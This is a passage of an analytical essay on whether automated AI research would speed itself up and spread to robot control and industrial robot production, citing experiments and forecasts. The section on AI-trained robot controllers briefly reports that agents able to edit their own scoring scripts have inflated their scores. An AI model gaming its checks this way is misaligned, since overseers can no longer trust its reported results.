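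That total leaves out the time needed to find each 30-fold gain. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so a 30-fold gain would take almost two and a half years. Research would have to go about 15 times as fast to find such a gain in the two months that a training run takes. On these numbers, training time would become the main limit only after research had sped up by about that much.

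The length of today's training runs is also partly a choice. A company that expects slow progress can train for months, since the finished model will stay competitive. If models went out of date in weeks, companies would stop training earlier and accept a somewhat worse model. They could also keep improving one model instead of starting over. Chan and colleagues mention better training efficiency and repeated improvement of the same model as possible workarounds, but say it is unclear how much either can help.

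Research also involves waiting, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. If ten experiments each depend on the result of the one before, a million researchers can't do them at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this limit to the usual model of the feedback loop, as a parameter separate from how quickly ideas get harder to find. The usual model already allows for duplicated effort, but economists have tested it mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues caution that it may not hold for a workforce that multiplies within months.

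### Fast progress on one part

A part that AI can't improve may also turn an acceleration into a short spurt, as in the earlier comparison with Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two parts, A₁ and A₂, as follows:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

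Suppose both parts start at 2, so A is 1, and AI improves only the second. The last column shows how strong the feedback loop is if every 1% gain in overall efficiency leads AI to improve the second part by another 3%.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Overall gain from a 1% better A₂ | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.20% | 0.6 |
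| 16 | 1.78 | 0.11% | 0.3 |
| 32 | 1.88 | 0.06% | 0.2 |

The loop starts well above the threshold of 1 but falls to it after A₂ doubles once, when overall efficiency has risen by only a third. The AI is no worse at research than before, but its discoveries matter less because the second part now accounts for a smaller share of the cost.

A spurt can also end because a part has little room left to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

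Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new networks. If they are right, AI is strongest in the areas that have contributed least to progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the progress they could account for, again on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a new network design. Improvements like those agents found in the nanoGPT speedrun, such as better step sizes and rules for adjusting weights, together contributed less than a factor of ten.

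But one spurt could lead to another. In the bottom row of the table, a 1% improvement in the neglected first part would raise overall efficiency by 0.94%, up from 0.5% at the start. A company would then move its people and chips to that part and train its AI to help with it. Whether these spurts added up to lasting acceleration would depend on how long AI took to become useful at each new obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues also think an AI with narrow skills could happen to discover something much broader, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples.

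### Slower loops, stopped loops and how to tell

A minimum training time would rule out growth to infinity, but premise 3 doesn't require that, and acceleration could go on for a long time before the limit mattered. A shortage of experiments is a bigger threat to the premise. If labour and chips are strong complements, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress on fixed chips has to slow down. Progress would also slow if it depended on large training runs. AI companies could relieve both problems by buying more chips, and progress might keep accelerating as long as they did, but premise 3 would be false because it claims acceleration without more chips. A part that AI can't improve would stop the loop only until somebody improved it.

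Ord notes that even if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Watching the pace of progress won't show which of these limits applies. Ord gives the example of an AI whose measured intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, measured intelligence would remain finite at every date, even though the growth looks explosive. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that companies at least report their generation times.

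Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

The survey would be cheap, but doubling the labour is too small a change to reveal much about σ. By the formula for research effort, twice the labour on the same chips gives 1.33 times the effort if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. No manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, the figures are about 2, 10 and 30. A company can test this by running a hundred times as many AI agents for a few weeks, though it can't hire a hundred times as many people.

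Some teams would need more chips as well as more agents. If a hundred agents achieve little more than ten, they may be short of chips, or they may all be having the same ideas. Giving them more chips would show which, because progress would resume only if they had been short of chips. Having the same ideas seems the more likely problem for METR's agents in the speedrun, because their progress levelled off even though the budget also paid for experiments.

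Finally, the company should test the teams' discoveries on models of several sizes, including very large ones. If methods found in small experiments help as much in models a thousand times larger, Eth and Davidson are right that AI researchers can work around a shortage of chips. If most of the gains disappear in the larger models, the number of large experiments a company can run will limit how fast its AI can improve.

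## From AI research to control of robots

The AI in an AI company's feedback loop must be good at AI research, but it doesn't need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. So premise 4, that the gains will extend to the physical world, would need separate evidence even if the loop overcame every limit on chips and training time.

### Skills that feed the loop and skills that don't

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which do other economically useful work. Better algorithms improve both kinds, but only the narrow ones help to find further improvements. Robot control is mostly a broad capability in this sense, because a company can improve its training methods without it.

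How fast robot control improves then depends on how much of each gain in algorithms reaches it. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.4% better at controlling robots, and call this 0.4 ε. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 10% a month, robot control improves by 4% a month. As long as ε stays the same, robot control speeds up whenever efficiency does. If ε falls as algorithms improve, robot control accelerates only if

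$$\mathcal{E} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon}{d\log A} > 1$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and 𝓔 is the percentage by which its rate of increase rises when A is 1% higher, so efficiency accelerates by itself when 𝓔 is above 1. The other term is the percentage change in ε when A rises by 1%. If 𝓔 is 1.2 and ε falls by 0.5% for each 1% rise in A, the sum is 0.7, so improvement in robot control slows down while AI research speeds up. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, it is growing by 13% a month instead of 10%, but ε has halved to 0.2 and robot control is improving by only 2.6% a month.

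Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause such a fall. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to beat people at optimising algorithms, a well-defined task of a kind computers already do well, but not enough for practical work that few datasets cover. They call dividing tasks this cleanly a strong simplification. An acceleration might first cover everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and later spread to other tasks.

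Robotics is a hard test for automated AI research. Picking up a cup is harder to repeat a thousand times than a small AI experiment, because each attempt takes time on a physical robot and someone has to put the cup back afterwards. Mistakes can break the cup or the robot. A legged robot also has to correct its balance many times a second, while a language model may take several seconds to decide what to do.

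### What "without human engineers" could mean

Premise 5 says that AI will master robots without human engineers. AI could replace them to very different degrees.

| Level of independence | What AI does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Programming a bought robot | Connects to the robot and writes or issues the commands for a task | The body, and often a ready-made controller for walking or gripping |
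| Training a controller | Sets up the practice, gathers the data, trains a new control model and tests it | The body |
| Designing the body | Chooses the joints, hands, motors and sensors, and improves them after tests | Materials and manufacturing |

A controller, which roboticists often call a policy, turns sensor readings into movements. If today's robot bodies are good enough, premise 5 requires only that AI can program them and train their controllers. Otherwise AI also has to design better bodies.

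### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in August 2025 trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. They were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Then they had to connect a laptop to the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and write a program to steer the dog. Finally, they had to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

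The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog. The other team believed a false claim it had found online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually got a hint from the organisers. However, the team without Claude was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the dog's position. Neither dog fetched the ball autonomously. Claude's team had trained its software to recognise green balls, but the software failed when the ball was on green fake grass.

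Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the initial prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task. The model's times are averages of three trials.

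| | Four tasks both teams completed | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | did not finish |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 20 times as fast as the better team, but it couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and tried to knock the ball back to the start, but controlled it poorly. A person doing this by hand sees the ball drift, works out how the last push caused the drift and adjusts the next one. One researcher with more robotics experience programmed the dog to fetch, so the dog was physically capable of it.

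These tasks involved programming an off-the-shelf robot dog, not training a controller for its legs. The human teams were also beginners who spent much of their day on connection problems, which mostly require reading documentation and writing code, so a professional roboticist would have been a tougher opponent. Still, Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. The progress was a by-product of general improvement, as premise 4 predicts.

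### Moving the joints or steering a controller

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's success depends on ready-made controllers. Language models were given several robot bodies to control, most of them simulated. A model could set the forces at the joints, write a control program, train a controller, or give high-level commands to an existing one.

Models that had to move the joints themselves mostly failed. None got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. In a simulated kitchen, where models controlled an arm by giving movement commands for its gripper, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. Part of the problem was spatial orientation. When Berman and colleagues let models move a marker across the gripper's camera view and ask what was at that point and how far away it was, Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten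 tasks rose from 6% to 32%. For the legged robots, the researchers also paused the simulation while the models thought. Controlling such a robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed 0.2 to 0.4.

The results were much better when a language model could supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. But on tasks the VLA had learned, every language model did worse than the VLA alone, because it overrode the VLA's good commands. On three new tasks that the VLA always failed, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

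None of the models completed one loop of an office corridor when controlling a real robot dog using the camera. They missed turnings, or turned and then lost track of having turned. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the dog towards the glass.

### The jump in autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, changed many roboticists' view of direct control. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm, paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth painting was very good. Earlier general models had mostly relied on a specialised controller to specify where a gripper should go. Astra could do this itself, but it paused for seconds at a time to reason. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was not yet very useful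 but had shocked people in the field.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better within two months. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese technology press article, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots. On 16 tasks with 30 trials each, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with the September model to 41.2% with Astra. Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts.

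Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes when playing a toy piano, using an abacus, or fitting parts onto a cart that a conveyor brought. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none had any laundry in the washing machine at the end of an episode. The models could do tasks that needed a correct answer and a precise movement, but they mostly failed with awkward or floppy objects.

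RoboColiseum, a comparison in simulation, showed a similar division. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all lost to the specialised policy Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the researchers added a hint to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

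### Whether better coding explains the jump

Premise 4 looks strong if these gains are a by-product of progress in coding, which is close to a narrow capability, and weaker if they come from training on robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot software evaluator Playground, has the best data on this. It combines many benchmarks into a rating on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots.

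Across 21 language models, those that are better at coding usually control robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly). But the newest leaders are far above this trend. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Two pairs of models show how loose the link can be:

| Change of model | Average coding percentile | Gain in robot rating | Odds multiplied by |
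|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points | 6.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 points | 1.5 |

The larger improvement in coding came with the much smaller improvement in robotics. Percentiles are a crude measure of coding skill, especially near the top, but Playground finds the gap on every coding benchmark that lists GPT-6.2 Astra. General intelligence scores don't explain the gap either. Playground suggests that AI companies have started to fine-tune their models for robots, though public results can't confirm this.

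If Playground is right, a company can choose to train on physical tasks and so strengthen the link that Cunningham and colleagues call ε. That makes capable robots more likely, but for now people presumably make that choice and arrange the training, so the jump is better evidence for premise 4 than for premise 5.

### Robots that people train

The most impressive factory result comes from a model designed for robots, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind introduced as its most capable VLA (Parada, 2026). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time, but Google has not disclosed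 the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line.

Progress on other tasks was fast and uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates that rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, had difficulty with tasks for multi-fingered hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in, and 44% for tying a rubbish bag.

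These results are evidence that AI can control robots, but people did the engineering. They also suggest that robots might become very capable before AI research is fully automated. The original argument would then have the order wrong, although its conclusion about robots would be right.

### AI that trains the controller

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries many movements in a simulator and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every time step its gripper is next to a cup, and 50 points for lifting the cup, which ends the attempt. If an attempt can last 100 time steps, the robot earns about twice as much by hovering beside the cup as by lifting it straight away.

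Eureka, a 2023 system, used GPT-4 to write several reward functions as code. A program trained a controller with each one in simulation, and GPT-4 then used the results to write better ones. People still supplied the simulated robot, its surroundings, and a measure of success. Newer systems also use AI to review video of the results. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes one that divides an instruction into subtasks, writes rewards for them, trains controllers, and then checks videos of the attempts against the recorded rewards.

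By November 2026, coding agents could write much more than the reward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews several such systems. The agents in HARBOR write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts for different simulators. On four tasks with real robots, controllers from one simulator succeeded in at most two of ten trials, while those from three others succeeded in four to nine. Another system, RoboCoach, succeeded 68% of the time on average on real robots, compared with 51% for reference controllers with matched budgets. It had at most 72 trials, so luck could explain some of the gap.

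Code that runs without errors is a poor sign of success here. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also reports a test in which Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, built simulated practice tasks for a four-legged walker, a humanoid and an arm. For each robot, nine of ten runs worked without errors, but none produced a successful controller. Another system, ARPG, succeeded in nine of ten runs for the walker, four of ten for the humanoid and four of ten for the arm.

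A simulator can model the world inaccurately, so some groups let agents practise on real robots. *ENPIRE* (2026) divides this into two stages. In the first, agents build tools that put the objects back after each attempt, check whether the attempt succeeded and keep the robot safe. People correct these tools. In the second, the agents run the controller, look at what went wrong, change the controller or its training code, and try again, all without human help. Adding robots makes this faster. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that controllers from this system reached 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins.

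The tools for resetting and checking matter because they make a physical task more like a computer task, which is easy to repeat and has a clear score. ENPIRE comes close to having AI train a controller and gather its own data, but people help set up the practice. *ENPIRE* treats this setup as one-time work, spread over many robots in later training. How much the need for human help matters depends on whether agents learn to build such tools for a new task on their own.

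In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) removes the human operator once the objective is set. The system records every result, recovers from crashes and accepts a new controller only if measurements support it. Yu doesn't claim that the system has better judgement than a person, and in the one series of controllers measured, it did not choose better versions than a human did. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes a similar limit in a project on four-legged robots. Agents edited code, launched experiments and sorted the results, but people directed each wave of research.

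If an agent can edit both the training and the script that scores it, its score may rise only because the test became easier. Agents in earlier AI research experiments did inflate their scores. Using a real robot offers some protection, since the cup is either in the rack or on the floor, but somebody still has to write the program that checks where it is.

### AI that designs the body

There is far less evidence that AI can design robots. The closest example in Williams's account is a model of a car transmission that GPT-6 Astra drew in engineering design software. The shapes in a drawing can be right even if the gears would wear out quickly. To test and improve the design, an engineer has to choose materials, build the part, load it until it fails and then revise the drawing. Each round takes much longer than editing code.

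After its first trial with the robot dogs, Anthropic made the same distinction between controlling existing hardware and designing, building and improving new hardware. Ilie and colleagues haven't shown that AI can do the latter, but they think it would be unwise to rule it out, because models that built their own software tools would also have seemed outlandish not long ago.

### Binder's argument from remote work

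Binder (2026) argues more generally in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots will follow from intelligence. Binder defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and claims that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, so an AI that can do all remote work has the skills to operate a robot and lacks only the machine.

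Binder argues that the machines are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years. They had little general use because they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. Machines could do skilled work when a person controlled them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built structures underwater and performed surgery from a distance. A robot doesn't need a perfect hand, either. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories could also change to suit robots, for instance by attaching a tool directly to an arm instead of giving the arm a hand to hold it.

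The example of remote operators makes the argument very strong, because operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, and an AI that can do every remote job can do that one by definition. It could also do the computer-based parts of a robotics engineer's work and use robots for much of the rest, which would support premise 5 too.

But this argument only explains what would happen after AI had learned every kind of remote work. Binder doesn't think that current systems are close to AGI, and deliberately assumes no recursive self-improvement to superintelligence. The argument doesn't show that AI which has automated AI research will go on to learn all other remote work. A system could be excellent at designing training runs and still be poor at animation or at operating a crane. Connecting premise 3 to premise 4 requires showing either that the skills of AI research carry over to physical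 control or that automated researchers could produce an AI with both sets of skills.

The second possibility is more promising. Automated researchers wouldn't need physical skills themselves to develop them in robots, just as people didn't need to be able to fly to build aeroplanes. They could treat robot control as another learning problem, as in the original argument. Whether they would solve it quickly depends on a few obstacles that more thinking might not remove.

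### Where the data would come from

Companies could train language models on text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of how people use their hands. RT-2, Google's first VLA, started from a language model in 2023 and also needed 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that somebody usually operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate the recordings.

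Collecting demonstrations for each task may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. If a task takes 300 demonstrations of two minutes each, one person can record them in ten hours. Ten thousand tasks would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. But this estimate depends on how broadly a task is defined. If a robot that has learned to fold shirts in one laundry needs new demonstrations to fold towels in another, the number of tasks has no obvious limit.

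Premise 5 also requires AI to make the demonstrations itself. Berman and colleagues suggest that even unreliable models could supply training data, since a company can keep the successful attempts and train a faster controller on them. This is expensive at today's prices. Playground reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, at about $115 per completed task. At that price, 300 demonstrations would cost $34,500, while a person paid $30 an hour could record ten hours of them for $300. The comparison is rough, because the hardest tasks would take a person longer too, but human operators currently look much cheaper.

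### The gap between simulation and reality

Robots can practice in simulators without operators, and AI can write many new simulated tasks. Williams expects this to be one of the first ways models like Astra speed up robotics. But simulators only approximate friction, contact and bending, and reinforcement learning is good at finding movements that exploit the errors. HARBOR's results varied so much between simulators that the choice of simulator and training setup could decide whether a controller worked at all.

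One reply is that an AI can also improve the simulator. It could train controllers in several simulators, test each controller on a real robot, and adjust the simulators wherever their results differ from the real ones. This needs far fewer real trials than learning everything on the robot, but it still needs some, and a small number of trials gives weak evidence. A controller that succeeds in seven of ten real trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An automated researcher comparing hundreds of small changes would need many more trials, or many more robots, to know which changes had helped.

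### Touch

People rely on touch to push a key into a lock or notice a jar slipping, but most training data contains only pictures and movements. After enough demonstrations, robots at the company Physical Intelligence inserted a key and spread peanut butter using vision alone. The designer who spoke to Scientific American had thought both tasks would require force sensors until he learned of this at the company. He said he had wildly underestimated what was possible with cameras and simple grippers.

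That is a good reply to the claim that touch is indispensable for such tasks. But it replaces the missing sense with more human demonstrations, so it supports premise 4 more than premise 5. The approach may also have limits. The earlier Gemini model scored much lower at screwing in a bulb than at unscrewing one, perhaps because lining up a thread is hard to do by sight, although other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

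### Reliability and speed

A 96% success rate is impressive in a demonstration but may be too low for a production line. Google's figures don't make clear whether the rate from the Mercedes trial refers to single brackets or whole sets. If it refers to single brackets, a robot collecting sets of ten would complete only about two-thirds of them without a mistake (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). If it refers to whole sets, the performance is much better.

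Robots can often try again. If each attempt at a pick succeeds 96% of the time and the robot notices every failure, only 0.16% of picks fail twice. Retrying works when the robot drops a bracket but not when it breaks a glass. It also requires the robot to notice the failure, which language models are getting better at. Berman and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising when a controller was about to fail.

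Low reliability also explains most of the cost in Playground's figures. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12, but nine in ten fail, so a completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace since September for another year, the top model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, particularly if the jump came from a one-time decision to train on robots.

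A model that thinks for seconds is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, however often it succeeds. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that this is one reason Astra won't take over all of robotics. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller local model in case its internet connection failed. The large model can still write or train the small one, as agents do in HARBOR and ENPIRE. Slow thinking therefore limits AI that operates a robot directly much more than AI that does the engineering.

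### Whether physical experience has to come first

Some researchers would reverse this order. They think general intelligence grows out of physical experience, so a system can't become generally intelligent first and learn about the physical world afterward. Children handle, drop and stack things for years before they can reason about them in words. Writers leave out what every reader knows from having a body, such as how a full cup feels different from an empty one, so a model trained on text wouldn't learn it. If these researchers are right, capable robots have to come before AGI, and human engineers will have to build them.

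*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) made the related claim that language models lack an embodied understanding of the physical world and that this prevents general use of robots. Results from 2026 have weakened that claim. Models that began as language models now lead Playground's index, and Claude's progress with the robot dog came without any special effort in robotics. However, these models have learned from images as well as text, so their results don't show how much a system can learn from text alone.

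Other results fit the embodiment view. Models got lost in an office, and one had to read that a pot has handles. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a compass that gave the robot's direction in degrees improved navigation for every model, which suggests that the models lacked the sense of where they are that animals have. If the jump in autumn 2026 came from training on robots, physical experience supplied something that better coding had not.

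The objection applies less strongly to AI research than to general intelligence. Choosing a step size or designing a network doesn't obviously require experience of handling objects, so a narrow feedback loop could run in a data centre even if the embodiment view is correct. But if that view is correct, automated researchers would have to collect physical experience before they could build an AI that was good at controlling robots. That would take robots, time and probably people to look after the robots.

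A company could test the stronger claim by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes robot experience, and comparing them on tasks that don't involve robots. If physical experience is a foundation for general intelligence, the model trained on robot data should be better at tasks such as planning experiments or explaining a mechanical fault. If it is better only at moving things, physical control is one more skill, and AI could learn it last.

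## Robots that build robots and chips

Even an AI that could control any robot perfectly could use only the robots that factories had already built. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made, and say that the number of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double. Making more requires motors, metal, electricity and chips to run the robots' AI, and people still do much of the work to produce these. So premises 4 and 5 could both be true and the physical world could still change slowly for years.

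### Four loops outside software

AI can also speed up its own development through money, chips and factories. These loops all have longer delays than rewriting code.

| Loop | Steps | Rough delay for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Better AI earns more, the company buys more chips, and the chips train and run better AI | Months if chips and data centre space are available, otherwise a year or more |
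| Chip design | AI designs a better chip, existing factories make it, and AI runs on it | A year or two |
| Chip factories | AI and robots build more chip factories and the machines inside them | Several years |
| Robots | Robots build more robots, and the factories, mines and power stations that robots need | A year to a few years at first |

Suppose an AI company owns $10 billion worth of chips, which earn it $5 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. If it spends all of that on more chips, its computing power grows by 50% a year at first, even if neither its models nor its chips improve. Better models can speed this up by raising what each chip earns, and investors can speed it up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. But once chip factories are at full capacity, extra money mostly raises chip prices.

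Better chip designs get more computing out of the same factories. AI could greatly shorten the design work, but each chip still spends months in production, and engineers have to test physical samples. New chip factories take longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series on the growth of an automated economy, puts the usual construction time for a factory at one to two years and the wait for some specialised equipment at over a year. Chip factories then need a long period of adjustment before they work well.

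Companies would have a strong incentive to build robots that could do most manual work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that a robot replacing a worker paid $50,000 a year would bring its owner at least $250,000 a year, and calculates that it would pay for itself in less than six months. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The number of robots wouldn't double that quickly, though, because both calculations value the robot's work at today's wages, which might fall as robots multiplied, and because the owner can buy a second robot only if somebody has the factory and materials to make it.

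### Human workers directed by AI

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to go through three stages. In the first, which doesn't require robots, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can follow their work and advise them. Someone who had never installed a heat pump could do it with an expert AI watching and explaining each step. The AI also uses what it sees to reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects.

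They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More manual workers | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

The first factor comes from studies, mostly of manual jobs, in which a firm's best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from differences between firms. *The Industrial Explosion* cites studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Using 1.7 instead of 3 for this factor would lower the total to about 7. The last factor assumes that people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work. One reader of the paper doubts that this could double the manual workforce quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers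 worldwide and many office workers might prefer unemployment.

Tenfold output would also take far more materials and probably more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that running every American plant 168 hours a week would roughly double the rate at which industry could reproduce itself, so longer hours alone would fall well short of a tenfold gain.

This stage could begin while robots are still clumsy, because it only requires AI to get better at cognitive work. But it would be a one-time gain, since people can only work so efficiently and AI can't increase the number of workers.

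### How fast robots could double

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and can make more of themselves. A network of factories makes the parts for machines that make other parts. Together, the factories and machines can reproduce the whole network, so no single robot has to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking. The estimate is loose, since they give "a few years" in an appendix and call the paper a rough research note. It is based partly on a scenario in which humanoid robots build their factories from scratch without human help. Real growth could be faster because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when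 demand was high.

They then estimate how much robot production would speed up as manufacturers gained experience. In many industries, costs fall by a similar proportion each time total production doubles. Across the whole economy, halving the cost takes about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five for robots, and assume that the growth rate doubles when the cost halves. If the first doubling takes a year, their assumptions give these times:

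| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times as many robots) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 12 months | 10 years |
| 5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.0 years |

The bottom row shows that the pattern can't continue indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar extend the same calculation to 100 trillion robots, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. Doubling then takes a few days in their conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive one. They give more weight to a comparison with animals than to this calculation. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

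Cheaper robots double the growth rate only if everything else that robots need gets cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar say that factories, machines or infrastructure could become a bottleneck if their costs fell more slowly.

### Very small machines

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to build, partly because they have more surface area for their weight, so they can absorb material faster. Bacteria, for example, reproduce much faster than larger organisms.

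There could also be a stage in between, in which small machine shops copy themselves and then build full-sized equipment. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a shop with all its equipment at a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. Nobody has built such a shop, and the molecular machines of the third stage are even more speculative.

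### Why this loop should start later and run slower

Davidson and Hadshar expect automation to reach physical work after cognitive work because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than manual work, companies have more records of how people do it, and it happens entirely on computers. They also expect the physical loop to run more slowly. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years.

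The claim about speed seems better supported than the claim about order. Robots may become very capable before anyone has fully automated AI research, but building factories would still take longer than copying a program.

But the physical loop may also be more reliable. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a software loop on fixed chips stops if it runs out of new ideas, while robots can keep building more robots without new ideas, so their number can grow exponentially. Software progress accelerates only if returns to research are above 1, but robot production needs only some fall in costs as it expands. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself,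 while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

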